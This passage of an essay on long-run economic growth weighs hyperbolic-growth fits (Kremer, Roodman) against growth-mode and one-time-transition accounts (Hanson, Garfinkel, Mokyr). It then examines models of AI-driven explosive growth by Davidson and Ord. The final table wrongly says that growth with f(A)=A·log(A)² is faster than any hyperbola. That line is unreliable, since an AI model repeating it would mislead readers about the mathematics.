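Roodman preferred output to population because he thought it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series has 36 observations and runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The population figures before 1500 come from the same historical atlas Kremer used. Incomes come from Angus Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 CE and the years since 1500. Between those early dates, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. As he acknowledges, this makes average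 income fall after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

He left out everything before 10,000 BCE in his preferred version, partly because the same equation might not hold before and after people developed language. Before people could talk, a better hand axe may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever first made it.

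The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time the world economy doubled, its growth rate rose by a factor of about 2^0.55, or 1.46. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, which is 11 standard errors below the estimate. When Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated output. In a sample of 20 simulated histories, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

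In half of the simulations that start from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This probability assumes that the equation has held for the past 12,000 years and will continue to hold. It leaves out the much larger chance that the equation is wrong or has stopped applying. Roodman himself calls the result implausible and notes that it conflicts with the laws of physics.

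Different choices of data change the date, as the next table shows.

| Data | Estimate of B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early output lower than estimated | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output higher than estimated | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Starting a million years ago | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Starting a million years ago, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
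| 10,000 BCE to 2000 only | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 only, with DeLong's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

The estimate of B is fairly stable, but the predicted date of the explosion is sensitive to recent growth. With data through 2000, the median year is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was almost as far off in 2019 as it had been in 2000. The date estimated from DeLong's figures has already passed.

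When the data start a million years ago and include yearly figures after 1950, the equation gives early humans a 98 percent chance of never reaching an economic takeoff. Either people have been very lucky, or no single equation covers the whole period. Roodman thinks the equation is surely incomplete, which seems the better explanation.

Roodman also fitted the equation to other quantities. The median projected year for world population to become infinite is 2175, because the fall in birth rates is strong evidence against an early date. The equation fits output per person badly, both for the world and for France, which he used as a stand-in for the frontier economy. Most of the simulated histories of output per person explode thousands of years before the present, because no single setting of the equation allows for a very long stagnation followed by a sudden rise. The long curve therefore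 supports, at most, an old trend in total output. It doesn't support one in living standards, which are what most people have in mind when they say that the Industrial Revolution changed everything.

### Did the Industrial Revolution fit the curve?

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, Roodman's series lies close to a straight line, and the Industrial Revolution is a barely visible bump. But logarithmic scales make large departures from the line look small. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account of the same research, describes a stricter test. For each date, Roodman fitted the equation only to earlier data, simulated what could have come next, and checked where actual output fell relative to the simulations.

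For 1820, he fitted the model to data up to 1700. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95% of the simulations. That alone could be chance. But output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even though those fits included some of the fast growth of the Industrial Revolution. The four observations since 1990 are all low relative to the simulations.

If the equation were right, the results would scatter evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A run of high values followed by a run of low ones means the equation is missing something. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from the earlier record.

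This is a serious problem for the idea that the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were an ordinary part of the curve. Even if all the ancient figures are accepted, that idea still has to be reconciled with growth that ran ahead of the trend for a century and later fell behind it. The low values since 1990 are consistent with the world economy's doubling time, which stopped shrinking around 1970.

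### Explosion or collapse

Roodman took the equation seriously despite its predicted infinity, partly because it is closely related to the standard economic theory of growth. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

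Robert Solow's standard growth model, from the 1950s, avoids this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich or poor a society is. This assumption makes economies in the model settle into steady growth. When Roodman let technology depend on output, as the other inputs do, steady growth almost never occurred, and the simulated economy either went into runaway growth or decayed.

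Very small differences in starting conditions could decide whether the economy exploded or stayed poor. In two of his simulations, the economy began with plenty of people but little technology, capital or skill. When the initial stock of each was 0.03117 units, the economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800. When it was 0.03107, the economy never escaped poverty, so the two starting points lay on either side of a watershed of the kind Maxwell described.

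Roodman then added natural resources to the model, which sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. The explosion came about a thousand years sooner, because the stock of resources had been growing. But the same feedback that made output soar also exhausted the resources, and the economy collapsed to nothing almost at once.

He does not offer this as a forecast, because the simulated people never change their behaviour, whereas real people could switch to cleaner energy or invest more in protecting their water. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that economists' usual assumption of steady growth makes explosion and collapse seem less likely than they are.

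Output per person in the United States has grown steadily for two centuries, which is evidence against a long-run trend of acceleration. Roodman replies that no theory explains this steadiness as simply as feedback explains acceleration, so it could be a temporary pause in the acceleration. His point about theory is fair, but 200 years is a long time for a pause, and those years have the best data. His argument is a good reason to allow for a wide range of futures, but it only weakly supports expecting a particular one.

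### Garfinkel's attack on the ancient figures

All of this work relies on population estimates for thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's regression treats these figures as separate observations, but they may reflect little more than one writer's idea of how population probably grew.

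Kremer had considered a similar worry. He argued that the compilers of his main source, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, seemed to believe that population jumped after each great invention and then levelled off, which should have biased the figures against his theory. He also showed that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If the figure for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. These are good answers to the charge of bias, but they don't help if the figures contained hardly any information to begin with.

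Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which assume that more people leave more datable remains. He judged the better-founded series to be weakly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He also thought that Kremer's theory gives invention too large a role in early growth. Farmers could, for instance, feed more people by clearing more land, without any new idea.

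He accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no sign that this continued an older trend, and he thought a one-time transition explained the evidence at least as well.

The ancient trend is fragile, because raising one very uncertain estimate, the population in the year 1, by 50 percent is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. In Kremer's table, the population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500. At that rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years. In the table it grew only 42-fold, from 4 million, so growth seems to have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, growth after that date was much slower, and the same rate would have produced a 30-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years. The actual increase would have been 64-fold, which means growth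 would have slowed after the year 1.

Garfinkel also ran an analysis like Kremer's using only the population figures up to 1700. The exponent B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both ordinary exponential growth and strong acceleration. The figures up to 1700 are therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had calculated the doubling times of the world economy, agreed with much of this in his reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are extremely noisy and that, without them, there is very little information about whether growth accelerated between 10,000 BC and 1500. But he did not think this favoured Garfinkel's side, because throwing out bad data removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. People are then left with what they already had reason to believe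 and the better data from after 1500.

Christiano thought that both pointed towards continuous acceleration. The main rival model has three separate periods, each with its own constant growth rate. It needs several rates and the dates when one replaced another, while hyperbolic growth with random shocks needs only a few numbers. Extra parameters let almost any model fit the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence. He also argued that three constant rates fit the data since 1500 very badly, because the growth rate kept rising during that time.

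He noted that the supposed turning point in the archaeological data came at a different time in each region. Continuous growth with random shocks would also produce bursts at different times, and someone looking back could easily mistake the start of each burst for a revolution. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population at all while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

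The point about parameters is valid but limited. Another participant in the discussion found it only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of how similar systems behave can easily outweigh a difference in simplicity. Many technologies, for example, improve quickly for a while and then level off. The period since 1500 doesn't settle the matter either, because a single transition that took a few centuries to spread around the world would also make the growth rate rise throughout that time.

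### How much of the long curve is left

Population certainly grew much faster after 1500 than it had on average before, even though the ancient figures are doubtful. It rose from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500, an average of 0.04 percent a year. If the first figure is ten times too high, the average is still only 0.06 percent. Between 1500 and 1900 it was 0.34 percent. No plausible error in the ancient figures could remove a difference that large.

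Part of the mechanism also remains plausible. It is hard to deny that more people have more ideas, at least up to a point, and the separated land masses are some evidence that this mattered over thousands of years. The theory does not need Kremer's exact proportion, because any B above zero makes growth accelerate. Showing that B is not 1 would therefore not refute Roodman's weaker version.

The evidence does not support a smooth curve between the two ends. Much of the straightness of Scott Alexander's graph of doubling times, in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), comes from logarithmic scales and guessed numbers. Where the figures are good enough to test, Roodman's own results show the nineteenth century above the line and recent decades below it. For the 11,000 years before 1500, the record is too poor to show whether the growth rate climbed gradually or stayed low until something changed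 it.

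## Was the Industrial Revolution a jump between growth rates?

Economic growth may have stayed low for thousands of years and then risen to a new level within a century or two. On this view, economic history is a series of long periods, called growth modes, each with its own roughly constant growth rate, and the Industrial Revolution was the transition from one mode to the next. Within a mode, growth does not speed up as the economy gets larger, whereas in the hyperbolic theories of Kremer and Roodman it does.

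### Steady parts, accelerating total

An economy's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts starts growing faster. Suppose an economy has an old part that produces 99 units and grows by 0.1 percent a year, and a new part that produces 1 unit and grows by 2 percent. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by size, so it starts at 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.12 percent.

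| Year | Old part | New part | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 109 | 7 | 0.22% |
| 200 | 121 | 52 | 0.68% |
| 250 | 127 | 141 | 1.10% |
| 300 | 134 | 380 | 1.51% |
| 400 | 148 | 2,755 | 1.90% |

The economy's overall growth rate rises about ninefold in 250 years, to 1.1 percent, although each part grows at a constant rate. For the first century, the new part barely shows up in the total. Eventually the new part makes up nearly the whole economy, and overall growth levels off just below 2 percent.

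Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, thinks that apparent jumps mostly arise in this way. In the discussion that followed *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he gave the example of early farming. If total food is what people forage plus what they farm, its growth rate can change quite abruptly once farming supplies more than foraging. He thought that people had far too many explanations for the Industrial Revolution, rather than one that was equally compelling.

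### Hanson's hunters, farmers and industry

Robin Hanson, one of Vinge's critics in 1998, turned the idea of growth modes into a mathematical model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Roodman credits him as the first to study output rather than population over so long a period.

Most of the figures are Brad DeLong's, but Hanson replaced the oldest ones, which relied on forty-year-old speculation, with population estimates that draw on genetic evidence. These put about 10,000 people on Earth two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The hunting mode is therefore based on little more than these two estimates and a third, of 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

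Hanson first added up exponential curves, as in the example above, and needed four to get a good fit. Three could naturally be interpreted as hunting, farming and industry, but the other, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He then tried a more flexible way of combining the curves, which needed only three.

| Mode | Doubling time (simple sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (flexible version) | Largest from |
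|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The flexible version combines an old mode of size x and a new mode of size y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

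When a is 1, the total is the sum of the modes. When a is large, the total is close to whichever mode is larger, so growth switches suddenly when one overtakes the other. When a is close to zero, the switch is very gradual.

The total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with each mode weighted by its size raised to the power a. Suppose the new mode is a hundredth of the size of the old one. In a simple sum, where a is 1, the new mode gets 1 percent of the weight. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 when farming replaced hunting, which gives a new mode of that size almost no weight. He estimated 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which gives the new mode 39 percent. Industry could therefore affect growth long before it was large.

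Hanson's economic explanation is that farming and hunting competed for the same land and workers, so farming mostly replaced hunting. But farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed people to work in industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

An earlier draft gave 2019 instead of the table's 2020. That date puzzled Finney (2000), who asked whether farming could really still produce more than industry worldwide. Hanson's May 2000 version accepts that the labels can't be literal, because much of the non-farming economy would have to belong to the old mode. Hanson suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, as in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

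That would make science the small, fast-growing part of the economy in 1750. But Hanson also cites the number of important discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers, which doubled every 10. With so many measures to choose from, one was likely to come close to the model's doubling time.

### A doubling every two weeks

Hanson then asked what would happen if another transition resembled the earlier ones. He treated the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years, as a mode before hunting. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than brains had, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Dividing an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of these factors gives a new doubling time of roughly 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every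 two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from the close agreement of just three ratios. One compares the growth rate of human economies with that of animal brains, and Hanson noted that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in output. Only the other two compare one human economy with another.

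The estimate also depends on using the flexible version of the model. With the simple sum, the same method gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Switching versions can change the answer from two weeks to four years, even though the two fit history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent.

The date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings of each mode by itself, rather than of total output, and got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

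Hanson tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The flexible version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the takeover by industry around 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, so he concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

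Hanson's forecasts changed considerably between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from the same month, he argued from the supply of investment instead and suggested roughly another century and a half. In March 2000 he announced a revised draft, titled *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, and wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. He was more careful in the December 2000 abstract, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

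Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) forwarded to the Extropians email list, gives an economic doubling time of 7 to 16 days, beginning within about 70 years. The longest doubling time he mentioned had been four years in 1998. Six more years of data can't account for a change that large, so it must have come mainly from his choices about the model and the ancient figures. His later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* has the economy doubling every month or faster within about a century.

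Finney also noticed a tension with Hanson's earlier argument that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a widely useful technology such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to start very fast growth quickly. The 2004 essay proposes an exception for machines that can do almost everything people do, because growth would no longer have to wait for more people. The historical pattern contains no earlier case of this, so the argument has to be judged on other grounds.

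### One jump and no series

In Ben Garfinkel's alternative to the hyperbolic curve, there was a single transition around the time of the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier to growth disappeared, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new kind of feedback began. He admits that this is vaguer than Kremer's theory, but he leans towards it for several reasons.

One objection to Kremer's theory is that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. If more people mean more invention, China looks like a more likely starting place, since it had roughly 30 times as many people and comparably advanced technology. Kremer could answer that his theory applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to separate countries, but then it can't explain why one small country pulled ahead. Garfinkel also notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their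 history, which suggests that bad institutions can hold back growth for decades whatever the size of the population.

The source of growth may have changed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* that growth before 1750 came mainly from trade and better institutions. When merchants can trust distant partners and courts enforce contracts, people can specialise in what they do best, and output can grow for centuries without new technology. Imperial Rome and the medieval cities of Italy and Flanders grew rich mostly this way.

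People in those centuries made important inventions, such as the mechanical clock and movable type, but they seldom understood why their techniques worked. Mokyr describes "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". An ironmaker who doesn't know why one batch is better than another has to find each improvement by trial and error, so a breakthrough may lead to few others. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, says that earlier spells of growth "always stopped eventually".

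After 1760, advances in cotton, iron and steam led to further advances instead of petering out. Mokyr thinks this was possible because practical skill and scientific knowledge began to improve each other, and because knowledge became easier to find. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and the Nobel page *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarises his finding that innovation needs scientific explanations to become self-generating.

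In Mokyr's figures, average growth of 0.15 to 0.20 percent a year, with frequent setbacks, gave way to much steadier growth of 1.5 percent or more. He also shows that modern rates can't be old. British income per person was about $4,100 in 1890, in 1990 dollars, and then grew by 1.4 percent a year. If it had grown that fast for the previous 300 years, the average person in 1590 would have had an absurdly low $61 a year. This calculation is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual rise in growth.

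In another article, Mokyr calls the assumption that there was no growth before 1800 a "gross oversimplification" and stresses how long the Industrial Revolution took to affect output per person. In his account, the break around 1760 was a change in what causes growth, and the higher growth rate came decades later. One would expect this delay if self-sustaining invention began in a few industries that were still a small part of the economy.

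His account explains why growth lasted more convincingly than it shows that earlier invention mattered little. He admits that "relatively little" is hard to define as a description of what people knew about their work. Productivity in England also seems to have started rising around 1600, well before the breakthroughs in cotton and steam.

### Getting a jump out of gradual change

Some economists have tried to explain both the long stagnation and the escape from it with a single model. Galor and Weil (1999), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, start from the same feedback as Kremer, in which more people produce more ideas. They add parents who choose between having more children and giving each child more education:

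1. While technology changes slowly, children learn all they need by watching their parents. Schooling has little value, and better technology mostly leads to more people.
2. The growing population gradually speeds up invention.
3. When technology changes quickly, parents' knowledge goes out of date and schooling becomes more valuable, because educated people are better at judging and using new methods.
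4. Parents begin to educate their children. Educated children grow up to improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable still.
5. At first, rising incomes also allow families to have more children. Eventually parents put so much into each child's education that they have fewer children, and income per person rises quickly.

In the model, poverty is stable while the population is small. After a plague or a good harvest, incomes drift back to their previous level. Once the population is large enough, this equilibrium disappears and the economy moves towards fast growth. A slow, smooth increase in population can therefore cause a change of growth regime.

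In an intermediate stage, both poverty and fast growth are stable. An economy that starts poor stays poor, though a large enough shock to education or technology could push it into fast growth early. Galor and Weil did not pursue this possibility, but it would allow luck to affect when fast growth began.

The historical figures fit the later steps better than the earlier ones. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But British growth had already begun to speed up before most of this happened, so schooling better explains how modern growth continued than how it started. Mokyr also objected that Galor and Weil linked technology to changes in family size without examining the connection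 closely.

The economist Charles Jones put more weight on institutions. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, uses this equation for the number of new ideas:

new ideas = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of people looking for ideas, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ sets the general pace. Jones sets λ at 3/4 because people working at the same time often discover the same thing. He sets φ at 1/2, so that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. R depends on the population and on the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patronage.

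In Jones's model, people become richer only if better technology raises income per person by more than crowding on a fixed amount of land lowers it. Otherwise, population and technology keep growing forever but nobody becomes richer, and no industrial revolution happens. With the values Jones chose, the effect of technology is larger. When he held the inventors' share at half a percent throughout, the simulated economy still stagnated for thousands of years and then took off at around the right time.

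This simple version predicted too many people, so Jones let the inventors' share change over time to match the population record. Between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century, the number of new ideas a year rose about 110,000-fold. The larger population contributed a factor of 108, the larger stock of ideas a factor of 4, and the larger inventors' share a factor of 245. When he removed the large improvement he had attributed to the twentieth century, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later.

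He concludes that, at least with these values, an industrial revolution was inevitable, but it need not have happened when it did. Good institutions also have more effect in a larger population, because the same reward for inventors produces many more ideas when billions of people can respond to it. The ancient world's smaller population may be why its bursts of invention faded.

The factor of 245 deserves much less trust than the general argument. Jones assumed, rather than measured, that inventors received 5 percent of output in the twentieth century, and for earlier periods he calculated whatever share would make the model match population growth. Those calculated shares therefore also reflect anything else that affected population. In his results, inventors receive nothing from 1100 to 1500, the period that produced Gutenberg's press, or in the seventeenth century, when Newton was working.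 Those were times of plague, war or slow population growth, and some of that appears in the model as a lack of invention.

The models of Galor and Weil and of Jones both combine an old feedback with a new kind of growth, so neither fully supports one side of the dispute. If they are broadly right, Kremer identified a force that made the Industrial Revolution possible, while education or institutions helped determine when it came and how fast growth became.

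### What would tell a jump from a curve

The most direct test would be the growth rate between the start of farming and 1500. It should have been roughly constant if farming was a single growth mode, and should have risen with population if growth was hyperbolic. The data for those years are too poor to show which happened.

Better evidence comes from comparing how much growth speeds up with how much the economy expands. In the example with old and new parts, the total becomes 2.7 times larger in the first 250 years, while its growth rate rises ninefold. In a hyperbolic economy with B equal to 1, the growth rate would have risen only 2.7-fold. Over the next 150 years, the total becomes almost 11 times larger, but its growth rate less than doubles. In a jump, therefore, the growth rate first rises too much for a hyperbolic curve, and then too little.

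Roodman's results have this shape, with the nineteenth century above his curve and recent decades below it. They are the best statistical evidence for a jump, but they are not conclusive, because a supporter of the curve can attribute the nineteenth century to a lucky run of inventions and the recent slowdown to falling birth rates.

National records could also help, because a real jump should be more abrupt in the country where it began than in the world as a whole. But if the rise in British growth was a change of mode, the change took well over a century.

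Hanson's flexible formula can fit such a slow change, which partly answers Christiano's complaint that three constant growth rates fit the data since 1500 badly. But a formula that allows anything from an instant switch to an almost endless one is hard to refute. Hanson reports that the best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent, far worse than either of his models. However, each of his models has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola needs about three. He also did not compare his models with a hyperbola that allows for random shocks, such as Roodman's later one.

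There are at most two cases from which to learn how growth modes usually end. More archaeology may improve the figures, but it can't increase the number of cases.

### Inside a mode, between modes or past the only jump

If the simple sum is right, the world has been in the industrial mode since about 1903 and output should double every 15 years, but every doubling since 1975 has taken longer.

The flexible version places the world midway between the farming and industry modes in 2020, with equal weight on each. Growth should therefore be halfway between their rates, at 5 to 6 percent a year, and still rising towards more than 11 percent. Actual growth is well below the predicted rate, even with DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods. This version, which Hanson preferred, is thus a form of the continuing-acceleration view, and growth over the past fifty years is evidence against it.

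A one-time transition fits the recent record better, because growth in the frontier economies has been steady and the theory doesn't require it to keep rising after the jump. Growth might even fade if the Industrial Revolution opened up a limited stock of great inventions that people have now mostly used. This is close to Shalizi's view that the singularity is over.

The models with a single mechanism are less definite. In Galor and Weil's model, growth stays constant if the population does and slows if the population shrinks. In Jones's main simulation, growth in income per person peaks around 2125 and then falls towards zero, although he noted that actual world growth seemed to have peaked in the 1960s.

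None of this rules out another jump. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) points out that if the Industrial Revolution did break with the past, particular new technologies can sometimes change growth for the whole world. Steady growth beforehand would be little assurance that no jump was coming. In the 2004 essay that Finney forwarded, Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the last one, starting from growth of 6 percent in 2040. In his scenario, the change in 2041 is no larger than a normal fluctuation, but growth is 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046.

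## Why did growth stop accelerating, and could machines restart it?

For most of history, societies grew more populous as they grew richer. In Kremer's account, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output kept growing, but the increase no longer led to more inventors.

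This explanation links the two ideas of a singularity. If growth accelerated because societies used their output to support more people, who invented things, then machines that invent things, like the one Good imagined, could make it accelerate again. A company can use its revenue to buy more computers far faster than parents can raise a child.

### Smaller families and harder problems

The dates fit reasonably well. British birth rates began to fall in the 1870s, around the time growth in the frontier economies reached its modern rate. World population growth peaked in 1968, near the end of the period when world output grew fastest.

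But smaller families can't be the whole explanation, because the population kept growing. The world has about six times as many people as in 1870, so in the simplest version of Kremer's theory, technology should be improving about six times as fast. The puzzle is worse if we count only researchers. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson notes that their number grew exponentially over about 80 years, while the growth rate of output per person stayed constant.

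One possible answer is that new ideas now take more research to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues compared the growth that research produced with the effort that went into it, and found that output per researcher was falling in every area they examined. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often just to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

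The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. The same figures could appear if research institutions had become less efficient, a problem that would be easier to reverse.

### What steady growth requires

Charles Jones's equation for ideas, which he also applied to the Industrial Revolution, combines these effects:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is still the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and L is the number of researchers. As before, δ sets the general pace, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. (In the version for the Industrial Revolution, 1−β appeared as φ.)

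Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ·L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the numerator, L^λ, is fixed while the denominator, A^β, keeps rising, so growth slows towards zero. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers.

The American figures give a rough estimate of β. Research effort doubled every 13 years, or grew by about 5.4 percent a year, while output per person grew by 1.7 percent a year. If output per person stands in for A, then λ/β is about 0.3, so β is about three times λ. With λ at 3/4, the value Jones used for the Industrial Revolution, the growth rate would halve in about 25 years if the number of researchers stopped rising.

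Steady growth therefore depends on a growing supply of researchers, and in the long run on a growing population. Roodman objects that the US population growth rate fell by three-quarters between the 1820s and the 2010s, yet income growth didn't slow. This is consistent with the equation, because a growing share of people went into research and Americans also used ideas from abroad. But that share can't rise forever. If nothing replaces human researchers, this theory predicts that growth will eventually slow, and Davidson's report calls stagnation a highly plausible scenario.

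### Putting software in the researchers' place

Suppose that programs can do research as well as people. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing power is available, C, and on how efficiently the programs use it. If A now stands for that efficiency, L equals C·A. Ord follows recent work by Davidson and others in substituting this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

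A better program now adds to the workforce that improves it. With computing power held fixed, the outcome depends on whether the exponent 1+λ−β is above or below 1, which means whether λ is larger or smaller than β. The table shows one case of each, with λ at 3/4 and efficiency initially growing by 10 percent a year.

| Efficiency (start = 1) | Year reached when β = 1/2 (exponent 1.25) | Year reached when β = 1 (exponent 0.75) |
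|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| 16 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 32.9 | 186 |
| Infinity | 40 | Never |

When β is 1/2, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula reaches infinity in year 40. When β is 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the programs doing the research keep getting better, and efficiency in year 40 is only 16 times its starting level. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first because their first doublings come about a year apart.

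A technology's record gives some guidance about which case applies. Under steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of its researchers. For the American economy this ratio is about 0.3, well within the slowing case. For computer chips it is about 5, because transistor counts grew by about 35 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent. A loop of this kind could accelerate if AI software resembles chips, but it would fade if the software resembles the economy as a whole.

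Ord points out that this model covers efficiency but not intelligence, so it describes ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the programs could also work on making themselves smarter. But he thinks that even with unlimited computing power, an AI system might be weak at tasks whose results can't be scored automatically.

### Davidson's larger loop

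Davidson asked whether AI could cause explosive growth across the whole economy, which he defined as growth in gross world product of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, the world economy would double roughly every two and a half years.

His loop resembles Kremer's, with AI systems in place of people. More AI systems produce more ideas, which lead to more wealth and better hardware and software, and those allow people to build more and better AI systems. More output again leads to more inventors, and to more workers of every other kind.

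This makes acceleration easier than it is with software alone. Suppose machines do all the work, each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and people invest a fifth of that output in more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year, and so does output. If new ideas then double what each machine produces, growth rises to 20 percent. Growth keeps rising as long as new ideas keep making machines more productive, even if each idea is harder to find than the last. Roodman makes a related point about the past, that growth can accelerate despite falling returns to research if all the other inputs grow too.

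The example assumes that machines can do everything and that energy, materials and land never run short. Davidson considered objections of this kind, including limits to automation, diminishing returns to research and the fact that no part of the economy has grown explosively so far. He found some partly convincing, but concluded that advanced AI could plausibly drive explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reached a similar conclusion after assessing nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but also judged that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

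### When does the loop reach infinity?

In his August 2026 paper, Ord asks how fast such a loop could run in the most extreme case. He starts with any rule dA/dt = f(A), in which capability A improves at a speed that depends only on its current level. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at the date t*. Otherwise it never does.

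A small difference in f(A) can determine whether growth becomes infinite in a finite time. When f(A) is A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite. When f(A) is A·log(A), successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of some unit of time, and so on. Growth is still faster than exponential because the doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time increases without limit.

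| f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A·log(A) | As the exponential of an exponential | No |
| A·log(A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
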